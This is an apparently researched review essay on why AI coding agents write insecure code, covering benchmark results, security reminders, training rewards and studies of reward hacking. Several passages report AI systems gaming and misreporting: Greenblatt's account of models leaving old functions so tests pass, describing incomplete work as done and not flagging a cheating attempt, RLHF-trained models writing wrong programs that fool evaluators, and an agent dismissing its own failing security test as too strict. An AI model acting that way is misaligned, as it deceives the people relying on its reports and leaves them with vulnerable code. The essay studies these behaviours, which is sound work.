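Sajadi, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Consider Security?*, tested how often models give such warnings. They put 300 programming questions from Stack Overflow to GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3. Every question contained insecure code, but none mentioned security. In one, a user asks why the text `%0A` keeps appearing at the end of web addresses. The user's code also contains `verify=False`, which turns off the check of a server's identity. All three models solved the `%0A` problem without mentioning the disabled check.

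For half of the questions, a Stack Overflow answer or comment had pointed out the flaw, and it may have been in the models' training data. The models warned about the flaw in 22% to 40% of these questions. For the other half, nobody on the site had pointed out the flaw, and the researchers had rewritten the code to make it unfamiliar. The models warned about the flaw in only 12% to 17% of those.

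Sajadi and colleagues then took 50 questions that had produced no warning from any model and gave them to GPT-4 again with something added. These are the numbers of questions where it then warned about the flaw:

| Added to the question | Flaw already pointed out online | Flaw not pointed out, code rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| "Address security vulnerabilities" | 19 of 25 | 6 of 25 |
| A scanner's description of the flaw | 24 of 25 | 20 of 25 |

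Three words telling GPT-4 to address vulnerabilities were usually enough to make it deal with the familiar flaws, so it could evidently recognise most of them and had simply answered the question it was given. It missed most of the unfamiliar ones even with that instruction, which suggests it lacked the skill to find them. In four of the 50 answers that followed a scanner's description of the flaw, GPT-4 dealt with the flaw but ignored what the user had asked.

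These models are old, but the newer agents in Sun and colleagues' experiment rarely volunteered warnings about their own code either.

### A parser that met its specification

Wu and colleagues describe how one model followed its specification and produced a vulnerable program. The task comes from a Java platform that stores settings for other software. Users can export their settings as a ZIP archive of files in YAML, a plain-text format, and import the archive later. The agent has to rewrite the export and import code. The specification requires the program to parse each file as YAML and leaves the details to the agent.

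Kimi-K3 read eleven other files, wrote the program in 207 lines, and parsed the text with a common YAML library in its default form:

```java
new Yaml().load(text)
```

In this form, the library lets a YAML file name a Java class, and it creates an object of that class while reading the file. An attacker could therefore upload settings like these:

```yaml
timeout: 30
note: !!java.io.FileWriter ["/tmp/marker"]
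```

When the server reads the second line, which looks like a setting, it creates a file. Another attack in the benchmark made the server contact a machine of the attacker's choice. The library also has a safe mode, `SafeConstructor`, which rejects such class names. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used it. Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 made the same choice as Kimi-K3, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's program didn't compile.

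Kimi-K3 took some care with the program. It wrote its own tests and noticed that a corrupt archive would produce a report of success with nothing imported, although the specification described a failure for that case. It fixed the problem and extended its tests from 27 checks to 33. The program passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests, and none of Kimi-K3's own checks used a malicious file.

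All the extra work went into behaviour that the specification described. The security experts who read Kimi-K3's failed runs found that it generally omitted whatever the specification didn't state explicitly. When its own tests revealed a security problem, it justified leaving the problem unfixed, for instance by concluding that the test was too strict.

This is good evidence that at least one model tends to read requests literally. But the experts found other habits in other models, such as GPT-5.6-Sol reproducing the original project's code. A specification is also the best available guide to what functional tests will check, so a model that aimed only to pass the tests would have put its effort in the same places.

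### Protections that come with careful code

If models did strictly what was asked, they would include a protection only by accident. On LSCBench, about a quarter of their working programs were secure without any request for security. Wu and colleagues grouped the tasks by the kind of defence they need. These are the combined results for all six models:

| Type of weakness | Functional and secure |
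|---|---|
| Memory safety | 34.3% |
| Path and file handling | 24.3% |
| Injection | 23.9% |
| Unsafe loading of data, as in the YAML example | 19.0% |
| Access control | 18.3% |
| Input validation and limits | 14.6% |
| Server-side request forgery | 2.4% |
| Information exposure | 0.7% |

In server-side request forgery, an attacker gets a server to fetch something the attacker can't reach directly. The last two rows amount to three successes in 126 attempts and one in 144.

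The defence against a memory error is usually a small check in the same code, such as making sure a list isn't empty before taking its first item. A careful programmer includes it even without thinking about attackers. In the last two rows, the defence depends on a rule about how people will use the software, and that rule isn't in the specification.

One such task comes from LocalAI, a program for running AI models. The agent has to write a function that fetches whatever a given address points to. If that is a file on the server's disk, the specification requires the agent's code to follow any links and read the file. GPT-5.6-Sol wrote code that did this and passed all 12 functional tests. But users supply the addresses, so an attacker could use the function to get the server's list of accounts. The official fix checks that the file is inside the folder meant for models, a check that none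 of the six tested models added.

Wu and colleagues conclude that current agents secure code as a side effect of writing it well. That fits the view that models do only what was asked, since the protections they include are mostly part of ordinary good work. But unstated rules are also harder to infer, so a lack of skill could produce much the same ranking. A missing memory check can also crash a program in ordinary use, so memory flaws are less hidden than flaws that leak files. The grouping of flaws is also rough, since within injection the models secured 35% of the tasks on operating-system commands but only 5% of those on code injection, where an attacker's text runs as part of the program.

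### What one added sentence did

Wu and colleagues also tested what happens when the request does mention security. They reran all 450 tasks on four of the six models with one more sentence, which asked for code that works and is also "secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities". The last column follows from the other figures:

| Model | Functional | Functional and secure | Gain in functional-and-secure rate | Vulnerable share of working code |
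|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 87.6% | 46.2% | 21.5 points | 47% (before: 72%) |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.6% | 38.2% | 16.9 points | 56% (before: 76%) |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 91.8% | 37.6% | 15.6 points | 59% (before: 75%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.4% | 19.1% | 1.1 points | 73% (before: 76%) |

The functional rates changed by at most about three points. For GPT-5.6-Sol, the sentence produced a net gain of about 97 functional and secure solutions. The model must already have been able to write these protections, so lack of skill can't explain why it had left them out.

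Every model still failed to produce functional and secure code on most tasks. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that the models lack security knowledge. The three models that responded to the reminder reached about 50% on memory safety, path handling and data loading, but stayed near the bottom on information exposure and server-side request forgery.

The reminder makes security part of the literal request, so a model that did exactly what was asked would also protect private files and passwords. The remaining failures therefore need another explanation. So does nearly all of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's vulnerable code, since asking for security hardly changed it. Wu and colleagues didn't rerun Kimi-K3, whose behaviour looks the most literal, with the reminder, so we don't know how it would have responded.

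### A paragraph of requirements for 400 applications

*The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* describes a test of a longer reminder on whole applications. The author wrote 100 specifications for web applications. Two coding agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5, built each one twice, from requests that were identical except that one ended with a paragraph of security requirements. These included parameterised queries (the placeholders in the safe login function), hashed passwords and secure cookies.

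Scanners reported an average of 20.1 possible problems per application without the paragraph and 13.5 with it. Both agents had reductions of about a third, mostly in problems that a scanner can detect from outside the application, such as missing security headers, which are instructions that a website sends to the browser. High-severity findings in the agents' own code fell from 103 to 54. The author did not check whether attackers could exploit any findings.

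The agents also treated the requirements as a list of features to build. The average number of outside software packages that an application directly relied on rose from about three to more than six. High-severity warnings about known flaws in outside packages rose from 198 to 344, although the number of warnings per package did not rise.

Some specifications described applications without users or accounts. There were 38 pairs of these applications, with one in each pair built from the plain request and the other with the security paragraph. Of the 38 built with the security paragraph, 36 included a package for logins or sessions. Adding a login package to an application that nobody logs in to follows the words of the request but misses their purpose, as a literal reader would. But 17 of the 38 built from the plain request also included such a package, which nobody had asked for. Some may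 have needed it for another purpose, such as remembering a visitor's choices.

The paragraph also made the request longer and more detailed, and the agents spent more time on the work. Claude Code's median time per application rose from 180 to 350 seconds. The experiment didn't include a neutral paragraph of the same length, which the author acknowledges would have helped to show how much of the improvement came from the security content.

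### Why reminders help more in some studies than in others

Urmi, Pourleyli and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Structure Redistributes, Not Reduces*, got much weaker results. They tested GPT-4o and a small Llama model on 424 short Python tasks, with several kinds of security instruction. None of these consistently reduced how often scanners found a weakness. With GPT-4o, high-severity findings fell from 20.8% to 13.6%, but low-severity findings rose from 32% to 43.5%.

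| Study | Models | Task | Method of judging | Effect of a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Six commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol | Short programs | Trained classifier | Safe code: 21.8% to 84.3% |
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-5.6-Sol | Parts of real projects | Functional tests and attacks | Functional and secure: 24.7% to 46.2% |
| *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts* | Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | Whole web applications | Scanners | Findings per application: 20.1 to 13.5 |
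| Blain and Noiseux | Five older models | Short programs | Solver | Vulnerable code: 64.8% to 60.8% |
| Urmi and colleagues | GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B | Short programs | Scanners | No consistent reduction |

The age of the models probably explains part of the difference. Xu and colleagues and Urmi and colleagues both took tasks from the CyberNative collection, yet the reminder made a huge difference with current models and little with GPT-4o. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts* reports that on BaxBench a general reminder helped only reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. A reminder leaves the model to work out what security means for the task, and newer models seem to do this better. Age can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro is recent and barely improved.

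The kind of task matters as well. According to the write-up of the 400-application experiment, reminders help most when an agent builds something from scratch and can choose safe settings, and least when it edits an existing project. SusVibes fits this pattern, since its agents work in existing projects and even hints about the exact weakness barely helped them. LSCBench fits less well, because its agents also work in existing projects, but three of the four models gained at least 15 points.

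Some of the disagreement comes from what the studies measure. Xu and colleagues' classifier doesn't check whether the code still works. This matters because Urmi and colleagues found that, under stricter security instructions, the models silently removed or rewrote dangerous code that the task had explicitly requested.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues tried security prompts on 1,126 real requests and measured the average severity of the flaws they found. Telling a model to act as a security researcher didn't reliably help, while giving it a scanner's findings usually produced the lowest severity. But average severity doesn't show how many flaws there were, so a prompt that removed only the minor flaws would raise the average even though the code had improved.

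The baseline request can also differ between studies. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking Security in LLM Code Generation through Real-World Risk Scenarios* that security guidance lowered the vulnerability rates of eight models by 37% to 45%. But in their published example, the request without this guidance already asks for secure code, and the guidance adds a list of specific risks. If their other requests follow the same pattern, the experiment measured the effect of listing specific risks rather than of mentioning security. In that case, a general request for security would have achieved little, since more than 56% of each model's code was vulnerable without the guidance.

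### What else a reminder changes

A reminder makes security part of the request, but it also points to a danger the model might have overlooked and signals that whoever judges the code will care about security. It would therefore also improve the code of a model that knew the defence but needed a cue, or of one that aimed to please its grader. This makes GPT-5.6-Sol's gain of 21.5 points weak evidence that the model does only what was asked.

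Xu and colleagues' results for small models help to separate the first two effects. The models did far better when the request named relevant weaknesses than when it named random ones. Both versions made security part of the job, so mentioning security was not enough for these models without the right cue.

One result from Deng and colleagues' experiment suggests the opposite, because the words "ready for production" reduced the number of flaws without naming any danger. Perhaps the agent had been working to a lower standard because nobody had asked for a higher one. But the same words also suggest that the code will be judged more strictly.

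Ma and colleagues' results count against a very strict form of the view. Some of their requests conflicted with security, for example by asking for a program that skips the check of a server's certificate. The models' code was vulnerable in 52% of these cases, compared with 66% when the request was merely vague. A model that followed every request to the letter should have done worst on the conflicting requests. The models may have done better on them because a dangerous instruction, unlike a vague one, brings up security.

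Agents also sometimes work on security without being told to. *SecureVibe* (2026) compared secure and insecure working solutions to tasks with unstated security requirements. In the secure solutions, agents had more often planned, written and tested relevant protections. Writing a protection correlated more strongly with passing the security tests (0.47) than planning one did (0.29). So an agent may look beyond the literal request and still fail to produce secure code.

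Requesters leave many expectations unstated besides security, such as a readable layout or a helpful message after a mistyped password. A model that did only what was asked would neglect these about as often as it neglects hidden protections. If it met the unstated expectations whose results the requester can see and neglected the others, taking requests literally would not explain the difference.

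## The view that training rewards what graders can see

Current models have largely stopped writing broken programs but still often write insecure ones, and copying doesn't explain the difference. On this view, the difference comes from the training that follows pretraining. That training discourages programs that don't work, because raters and tests detect them, but it does little to discourage security holes, which they rarely detect.

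### The argument in small numbers

A training score can reflect only what the grader observes. A functional test observes what a program does with inputs that somebody chose in advance, and a human rater observes whatever they can read or try out in the time they have. (Since developers overrate the security of their own finished code, raters probably miss many holes too.) A hidden defect changes neither observation, so code with the defect scores the same as code without it. Training therefore improves the visible part of the work and has no direct effect on the rest:

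value to the requester = visible quality + hidden quality

reward = visible quality

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes the same gap in another field. In reward hacking, a model scores well on a stand-in measure while doing worse at the intended goal. An answer with invented references looks as well sourced as one with real ones until somebody looks them up, a laborious step that raters usually skip.

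The missing term doesn't by itself make code less secure. That depends on what security costs. Suppose a model writes the safe version of a function 60% of the time. Suppose also that each round of training multiplies the share of each version by its average reward, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. After *n* rounds,

odds of safe code = starting odds × (average reward for safe code ÷ average reward for unsafe code)ⁿ.

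Real training methods are more complicated, but this rule is enough to show the direction. Here is what happens with some invented rewards:

| Situation | Reward, safe | Reward, unsafe | Safe share after 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions pass the tests equally often | 0.90 | 0.90 | 60% |
| Safe version loses 0.02 for extra length | 0.88 | 0.90 | 33% |
| Safe version fails 4 more tasks in 100 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 13% |
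| As in the first row, but with a security test on 1 task in 20 | 0.90 | 0.855 | 95% |

The login function fits the first row, because its safe version is no longer than the unsafe one and passes the same ordinary tests. The password check in Django fits the second row if training penalises length, because the safe version needs an extra dummy check. The third row resembles the BaxBench application whose functional test used the password `pass1`, which made code that required eight-character passwords fail. Over many rounds of training, a four-point difference in pass rate could nearly eliminate a good habit, though the difference is easy to overlook.

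The last row shows how much the argument depends on the hidden term being close to zero. A security test on one task in 20 would reverse the trend and slightly outweigh the four-point loss in the third row (0.86 against 0.855).

Improving visible quality can also improve hidden quality. For example, the memory checks on LSCBench can prevent ordinary crashes as well as attacks.

### A weak claim and a strong one

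The argument can support two different conclusions. The weaker one is that training never penalised the flaw, so the model kept whatever habit it already had. The stronger one is that training taught the model to aim at approval, so it takes care where somebody might look and would write safer code if it expected a security check.

In a school that never marks spelling, one pupil might spell badly because nobody has corrected the mistakes, while another knows how to spell but bothers only when spelling counts. Their essays could contain the same mistakes, and the marking scheme would be to blame for both, but only the second pupil would spell better in front of an inspector.

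The weak claim is about a model's training history and leaves open what the model aims at. A model could have learned the unsafe query from public code, never been penalised for it in training, and now write it for beginners and security experts alike. Under the strong claim, the model would treat the two groups differently, at least if it expected the experts to look for security holes.

*Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), by Alex Mallen of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses the term "fitness-seeking" for a family of motives centred on performing well in training and evaluation. Mallen expects models with such motives to do better work where people can check it. But he points out that models without these motives could show the same pattern. A model may lack good habits for hard-to-check work because it never got feedback on such work, or it may not try very hard at it.

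According to Mallen, a fitness-seeker would also guess how somebody might check its work and try to pass the likely checks. If it suspected that a coding task came with hidden security tests, it should therefore write safer code even when the request didn't mention them. The low rates of working, secure code on benchmarks are a slight problem for the strong claim, unless the models rarely suspect such tests or don't know how to pass them.

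The weak claim's premise is false for at least one developer, since the Qwen team included security checks in part of its reinforcement learning. Most companies publish too little about their rewards for outsiders to know how large the hidden term is, so people who apply the weak claim to commercial models are mostly inferring how the models were trained from the results.

### Two generations of Gemini

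If training acts mainly on visible quality, newer models should improve more at function than at security. Zhao and colleagues had a chance to look for this pattern because they ran two generations of Google's Gemini on their SusVibes benchmark. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro in three agent programs each. Their percentages work out to these numbers of solutions, out of 186 tasks, with the older model first:

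| Agent program | Functional | Functional and secure | Vulnerable share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Agent | 34 → 69 | 12 → 24 | 65% → 65% |
| OpenHands | 37 → 94 | 15 → 20 | 59% → 79% |
| Claude Code | 24 → 65 | 7 → 12 | 71% → 82% |

The newer model wrote a larger number of secure solutions in all three programs, but mainly because it wrote many more working ones. In SWE-Agent, the numbers of secure and working solutions both doubled, so the share of working solutions that were vulnerable stayed the same. In the other two programs, that share went up.

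Gemini 3 Pro may have completed harder tasks, which are harder to secure. To allow for this, Zhao and colleagues compared the models only on tasks that all four models in their experiment had solved. Averaged over the agent programs, 30.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions to these tasks were secure, compared with 21.4% of Gemini 3 Pro's. But in SWE-Agent, Gemini 3 Pro did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 36.4% of its solutions secure.

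These shared sets of tasks are small. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved at most 37 tasks in any agent program, so each task accounts for at least 2.7 percentage points. The comparison is good evidence that security didn't improve nearly as fast as functionality, but little evidence that the newer model is more careless.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that post-training can greatly improve how well code works but is not enough to make it secure. This supports the weak claim only indirectly, because the two models may also differ in size, pretraining data and much else. A model that did only what was asked would also improve more in function than in security, since the requests are only for working code.

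### Adding security to the reward

A more direct way to test the weak claim is to add the missing term to the reward and see what happens. Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, did this with a method called SecCoderX. (They are not the team behind LSCBench.) It has three stages:

1. The researchers started from collections of real vulnerable code. They had a language model suggest software projects in which similar code might occur, and then write programming tasks likely to provoke the same weakness. This produced 24,000 tasks covering 24 types of weakness in five programming languages.
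2. They trained a second model as a judge. It reads a program and decides whether the program contains one particular type of weakness, which the researchers name for it.
3. They let the model in training attempt the tasks and used the judge's verdict as part of its reward.

Rewarding safety alone would favour empty programs. Functional tests would prevent this, but writing them for 24,000 tasks would have cost too much. Wu, Du and colleagues instead rewarded the model for staying close to the code it had written for the same task before the training:

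reward = *F* + *V* + *L* + *V* × *L* × (1 + *S*)

- *F* is 1 if the answer has the right format, and 0 otherwise.
- *V* is 2 if the judge finds no vulnerability, and 0 otherwise.
- *L* depends on length. It is 1 if the new code is at most 30% shorter or 50% longer than the original, −0.5 if it is 30% to 50% shorter, and −2 if the difference is larger.
- *S* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how similar the two programs are in structure.

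Suppose the model originally wrote the unsafe login function. If it writes the same function again and the judge detects the flaw, it scores 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 2. The safe version, with a structural similarity of 0.8 (an invented figure), scores 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 × 1 × 1.8 = 7.6. An empty program would pass the judge's check but score 1 + 2 − 2 + 2 × (−2) × 1 = −3.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, averaged over two benchmarks. In the last column, each safe program gets credit in proportion to how well it works. The bottom row is calculated from the differences the researchers report.

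| Version of the model | Safe code | Functionality | Safe code, weighted by function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.6% | 57.3% | 32.5% |
| Trained with the full reward | 54.0% | 56.3% | 35.8% |
| Trained without the vulnerability term | 48.1% | 59.7% | 33.2% |

The bottom row is the most informative because it changes only one part of the reward. Without the judge's verdict, the code was hardly safer than before training, so the vulnerability term mattered. But that term wasn't enough on its own, because the share of safe code fell by almost as much when Wu, Du and colleagues removed the length term instead.

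The gains were also modest. On CWEval, the 7B model wrote safe code for 46 of 119 tasks after training, up from 40. A smaller Qwen model went from 39 to 50, and the older CodeLlama 7B from 28 to 29.

Part of the difficulty may be that a single score for a whole program doesn't identify which lines led to it. In *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards*, Quan, Li and colleagues (2026) had a teacher model mark the fragments that make each program secure, and gave those fragments an extra reward. On CWEval's C and C++ tasks, their version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B produced functional and secure code 38.5% of the time, compared with 28.9% for the original model and 26.9% for standard reinforcement learning without the fragment-level rewards. But they also trained their model beforehand on finding and repairing vulnerabilities, which on its own raised the rate to 32.7%.

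Security rewards can evidently make code safer. The weak claim predicts this, but the other explanations can account for it too. If the model had copied an unsafe pattern from public code, training could have replaced it with a safe one. If the model lacked skill, it could have learned from thousands of tasks with feedback. Wu, Du and colleagues infer that the model already had the knowledge and that the reward brought it out. That would also fit a model that had previously taken requests too literally.

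Even the strong claim is consistent with this view. Mallen expects fitness-seeking models to adapt to a new reward after very little training, because they mainly need to learn what now scores well.

In *SecPI*, Wang, Mündler and colleagues (2026) achieved similar improvements without any security reward. They selected 1,327 ordinary programming tasks in which a vulnerability was possible, and asked a teacher model to solve each one while working through a list of possible weaknesses and defences. They then trained other models to reproduce the teacher's reasoning and code when given the task without the security instructions.

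After this training, the share of code from QwQ 32B, an open reasoning model, that was both functional and secure rose from 48.2% to 62.2% on CWEval. The whole process cost less than $100. When Wang and colleagues trained the model only on injection flaws, it also did better on memory errors, so it had apparently learned a general habit of reasoning about security as well as particular fixes.

Adding a security reward can reduce vulnerabilities even if the lack of one didn't cause them, just as aspirin can relieve a headache that wasn't caused by a lack of aspirin. To show whether the missing reward was the cause, researchers would have to train the same model with and without a security term in its reward from the start of reinforcement learning, using the mix of tasks that a commercial developer uses.

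A security reward also misses some flaws. On four test collections, SecCoderX's judge found 81% of the vulnerable programs on average, and only 59% of its alarms were correct. The model being trained loses no reward for flaws the judge misses, and it may lose reward for safe code that the judge wrongly flags.

### Wrong programs that look right

Training on visible quality could turn visible defects into hidden ones, which would do more harm than leaving hidden defects alone. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on this. In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from human ratings or a cheaper substitute for them.

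Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards: what developers want, such as a correct program; what human evaluators approve of; and the automatic score that the model receives in training. The training score imitates human approval, so it doesn't penalize flaws that evaluators overlook. A model that learns to exploit this gap in the score may then fool people as well.

For the programming part of the experiment, the researchers used a small open model, Deepseek-Coder-7B, and difficult programming puzzles. They didn't have enough human ratings to train on, so they first watched how people judged programs. The evaluators mostly wrote a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average. The researchers therefore gave the model a reward of 1 if its program passed the two simplest tests for the puzzle, and 0 otherwise. This reward correlated with an evaluator's verdict almost as strongly as another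 evaluator's verdict did (0.59, compared with 0.63).

Ten students with Python experience then judged programs written before and after this training, without knowing which were which. They had ten minutes for each program, could run it and write their own tests, and earned more for correct verdicts. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its puzzle, and puzzles had 34 tests on average.

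The students approved 14.3 percentage points more of the programs written after the training, although these were hardly more often correct. The share of wrong verdicts rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. On puzzles that both versions of the model got wrong, the students accepted 29.6% of the earlier programs and 47.9% of the later ones. They spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so the rise in errors wasn't due to less effort.

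Before the training, a wrong program typically failed the first test a student wrote, but afterwards some wrong programs passed all three to five of a student's tests. In one example, only the later program got past the student, even though it passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the earlier one passed 58.3%. The later programs were also harder to read, with fewer small helper functions, so the students had to rely more on testing.

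All these flaws were correctness errors, meaning the programs gave wrong results for some inputs. Nobody checked the programs for vulnerabilities, so the result applies to security only by analogy. The analogy is fairly close, because both kinds of flaw go unnoticed when people test only simple and harmless inputs.

The weak claim is also enough to explain this experiment. Training rewarded passing two simple tests, so it selected programs that passed simple tests and failed harder ones. The model didn't need any notion of an evaluator to learn to write them. When Wen and colleagues used the full set of tests as the reward, the model's wrong programs misled people far less often. They didn't test whether the model would take more care if it expected a stricter evaluator.

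The researchers looked for signs of deception inside the model. A probe almost perfectly recognised flawed programs from a model trained to sabotage code, but it did little better than guessing on wrong programs from their own model. This could mean there was no deception to find, but *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* treats such a failure only as a sign that a probe trained on one task doesn't work on another.

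Later work has weakened the evidence from the experiment. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025) reports serious problems in its code, mainly in a separate part about answering questions on long stories. The program had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the model that assigned the reward never saw the story. The model in training therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly and learned to be persuasive instead.

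Chandna and colleagues repeated one version of this part with complete stories and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. They say the original team replied that it had deliberately limited the information because real evaluators also work with limited information. The published paper doesn't mention these limits.

The critics didn't rerun the programming part. They found that the study's code cut off the descriptions of roughly a third of the puzzles and limited the model's answers to 384 tokens. This limit may have encouraged dense programs, which would help explain why the students found them hard to read. But the critics would be somewhat surprised if these problems accounted for most of the effect on programs. They also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in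 commercial systems trained on user feedback. The 31.3% and 45.7% figures therefore show that the effect is possible, but they are a poor guide to its size in today's models.

### Greenblatt's case for "apparent-success-seeking"

In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt made a case much closer to the strong claim in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. He writes that current models oversell their work, play down problems and stop early while claiming to have finished. He calls this pattern "apparent-success-seeking", meaning that a model tries to look as if it has done a task well, even if its other goals suffer.

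Greenblatt bases this mostly on his own work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He once asked Opus 4.5 to convert a project to asynchronous code, which lets a program do other work while it waits. The model added asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones, so the existing tests still passed. In its summary, it described the old versions as useful for compatibility. When he asked whether it had really made the conversion, it answered that it had not.

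In another case, a model had to merge several attempts at a task, one of which got its high score by blatantly cheating. The model described the attempts without clearly pointing out the cheating, but identified it as soon as Greenblatt asked. He also found that the models tended to avoid testing their work end to end and instead ran narrow tests that were likely to pass, perhaps because failed tests had coincided with low rewards in training.

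His main explanation is poor incentives in reinforcement learning, caused by how developers grade tasks that are hard to check. If graders reward work that looks complete, a model can learn to skip the difficult parts and not mention it. He thinks this has become a fairly general tendency that also appears outside training.

Greenblatt often gives models very hard tasks and lets them run for a long time without supervision, so he probably sees more of these problems than most users. He expects far fewer of them when a person works closely with a model on typical software tasks. He suspects that a jumble of learned habits and motivated reasoning causes the problems, and he doesn't think the models have coherent hidden goals or intend sabotage. In many of his examples, he can't tell how much of the problem comes from a lack of ability.

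He thought it about 70% likely that the specific problems he described would be greatly reduced within a year, and about 45% likely that they would almost disappear. But he considered it very likely that similar problems would persist on tasks where even experts often disagree about the quality of the work.

Some readers thought Greenblatt had been too cautious. One replied that models doing their best to produce whatever training would have rewarded could explain everything he described, so there was no need to talk of subconscious habits. Another worried more that if developers fixed the obvious problems, models might seem trustworthy while their solutions to the hardest problems still only looked good. A third described AI agents that took part in a hacking challenge and simply marked the tasks as completed.

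The essay doesn't discuss vulnerabilities, and most research on insecure code uses the ordinary software tasks where Greenblatt expects less trouble. But one finding resembles the behavior the essay describes. The agents that Sun and colleagues tested could identify the flaw in about 70% of their own vulnerable programs when asked, but rarely mentioned it otherwise. In both cases, the question itself may have drawn the model's attention to something it had overlooked.

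Deng and colleagues' results fit the strong claim less well. When their agents knowingly delivered insecure code, they often added a warning or a comment about the risk. An agent that cared only about appearing successful would have had reason to leave these out, unless it expected graders to reward honesty.

One of Greenblatt's observations bears on the strong claim because it concerns who is judging the work. When an AI reviewer pointed out that part of a task was missing, the models often made excuses, such as time limits that didn't exist. They responded much more readily when a human user only hinted that something should be done. This could mean that they cared more about the user's approval. But a model that properly follows instructions should also give more weight to its user than to another program, and Greenblatt didn't run a controlled comparison in which the user and the AI reviewer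 raised the same objection.

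## Whether the defect rate depends on who is asking

Greenblatt's example compared two reviewers of the same work. For hidden defects, it would be more useful to compare two people who ask for the same login function in the same words, only one of whom can read code.

If the security hole comes from copying, lack of skill or a literal reading of the request, an expert and a beginner who can't read code should get it equally often. An approval-seeking model should give the beginner more hidden defects but no more visible ones, since it loses approval only for flaws that somebody notices. A model that served its requesters' interests might give the beginner fewer hidden defects, because an expert could catch a missing check before release, while a beginner has nobody else to rely on.

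The prediction about approval-seeking applies only to protections that cost the model something. In effect, such a model would add a protection when

chance that the requester notices it is missing × approval lost if they do > cost of adding it.

Suppose adding a protection lowers approval by 0.05, and leaving it out lowers approval by 0.5 if the requester notices (both figures are invented). An expert would notice 40% of the time, so the expected loss from leaving it out is 0.2, and an approval-seeking model adds the protection. A beginner would notice 2% of the time, so the expected loss is only 0.01, and the model leaves it out. Writing the login function safely hardly reduces approval, so even an approval-seeking model might do it for everybody. A comparison that used only such tasks could miss approval-seeking.

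### Why beginners might get worse code anyway

Beginners and experienced developers word their requests differently, and the wording alone could change the code. In *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?*, Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2025; not the SecPI team) tested this with 165 Python tasks. They wrote four versions of each request, meant to sound like an expert engineer, an intermediate developer, a junior programmer and a complete beginner. The versions were about equally long, and none mentioned security. The expert's version was precise and complete, while the beginner's gave only the general goal and sometimes contradicted itself. The models wrote insecure code more often as the requests became vaguer.

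An approval-seeking model could produce this pattern if it inferred from the wording who could check its work. The researchers' simpler explanation is that a model fills the gaps in a vague request with unsafe assumptions. Their junior version leaves out details such as how to validate input. If the expert version includes these details, it names a common defence without using the word "security". But in Deng and colleagues' experiment with deployed applications, a detailed technical request led to more flaws than a short one.

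A model may also match the style of the request. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) gave 34 open models 190,911 versions of real writing requests, in English of varying fluency. The models didn't repeat misspellings, but their answers mirrored the vocabulary and rhetorical quality of the request. If they do the same with code, an amateurish request would get amateurish code. Imitation could explain the mirroring, since careful questions in the training data probably tend to come with careful answers.

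Approval-seeking should affect mainly the hidden parts of a program, whereas style-matching should make the visible parts worse too. Records of real work usually don't allow this comparison. In *SWE-chat*, for example, the people who left nearly everything to an agent got more vulnerabilities. They may have been less able to check its code, but they may also have asked for different things in different words.

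Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, asked ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini to write three scripts each for office workers who don't program, such as one that sends emails to a list of people. Claude Code then reviewed the nine scripts and reported five vulnerabilities in each, the most the researchers had allowed it to list. The study didn't include scripts written for experts as a comparison. The requests also specified a Python version and particular software libraries, which few office workers would do.

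### A model that reacted to political names

The best-known evidence that requesters can affect a model's code is about who they are rather than what they can check. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, describes tests of DeepSeek-R1, an open model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025.

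Its researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security. The model's standing instructions described it as a helpful assistant that generates code. The researchers added phrases that were irrelevant to the task, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They ran each task five times in each of 121 configurations, for a total of 30,250 requests per model. Another language model rated how vulnerable each program was. It was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code on 85 programs that a person also rated.

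Without any added phrase, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's programs were vulnerable. When the instructions said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% were. CrowdStrike also reports significantly less secure code when the instructions mentioned the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in western China, or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned by the Chinese government.

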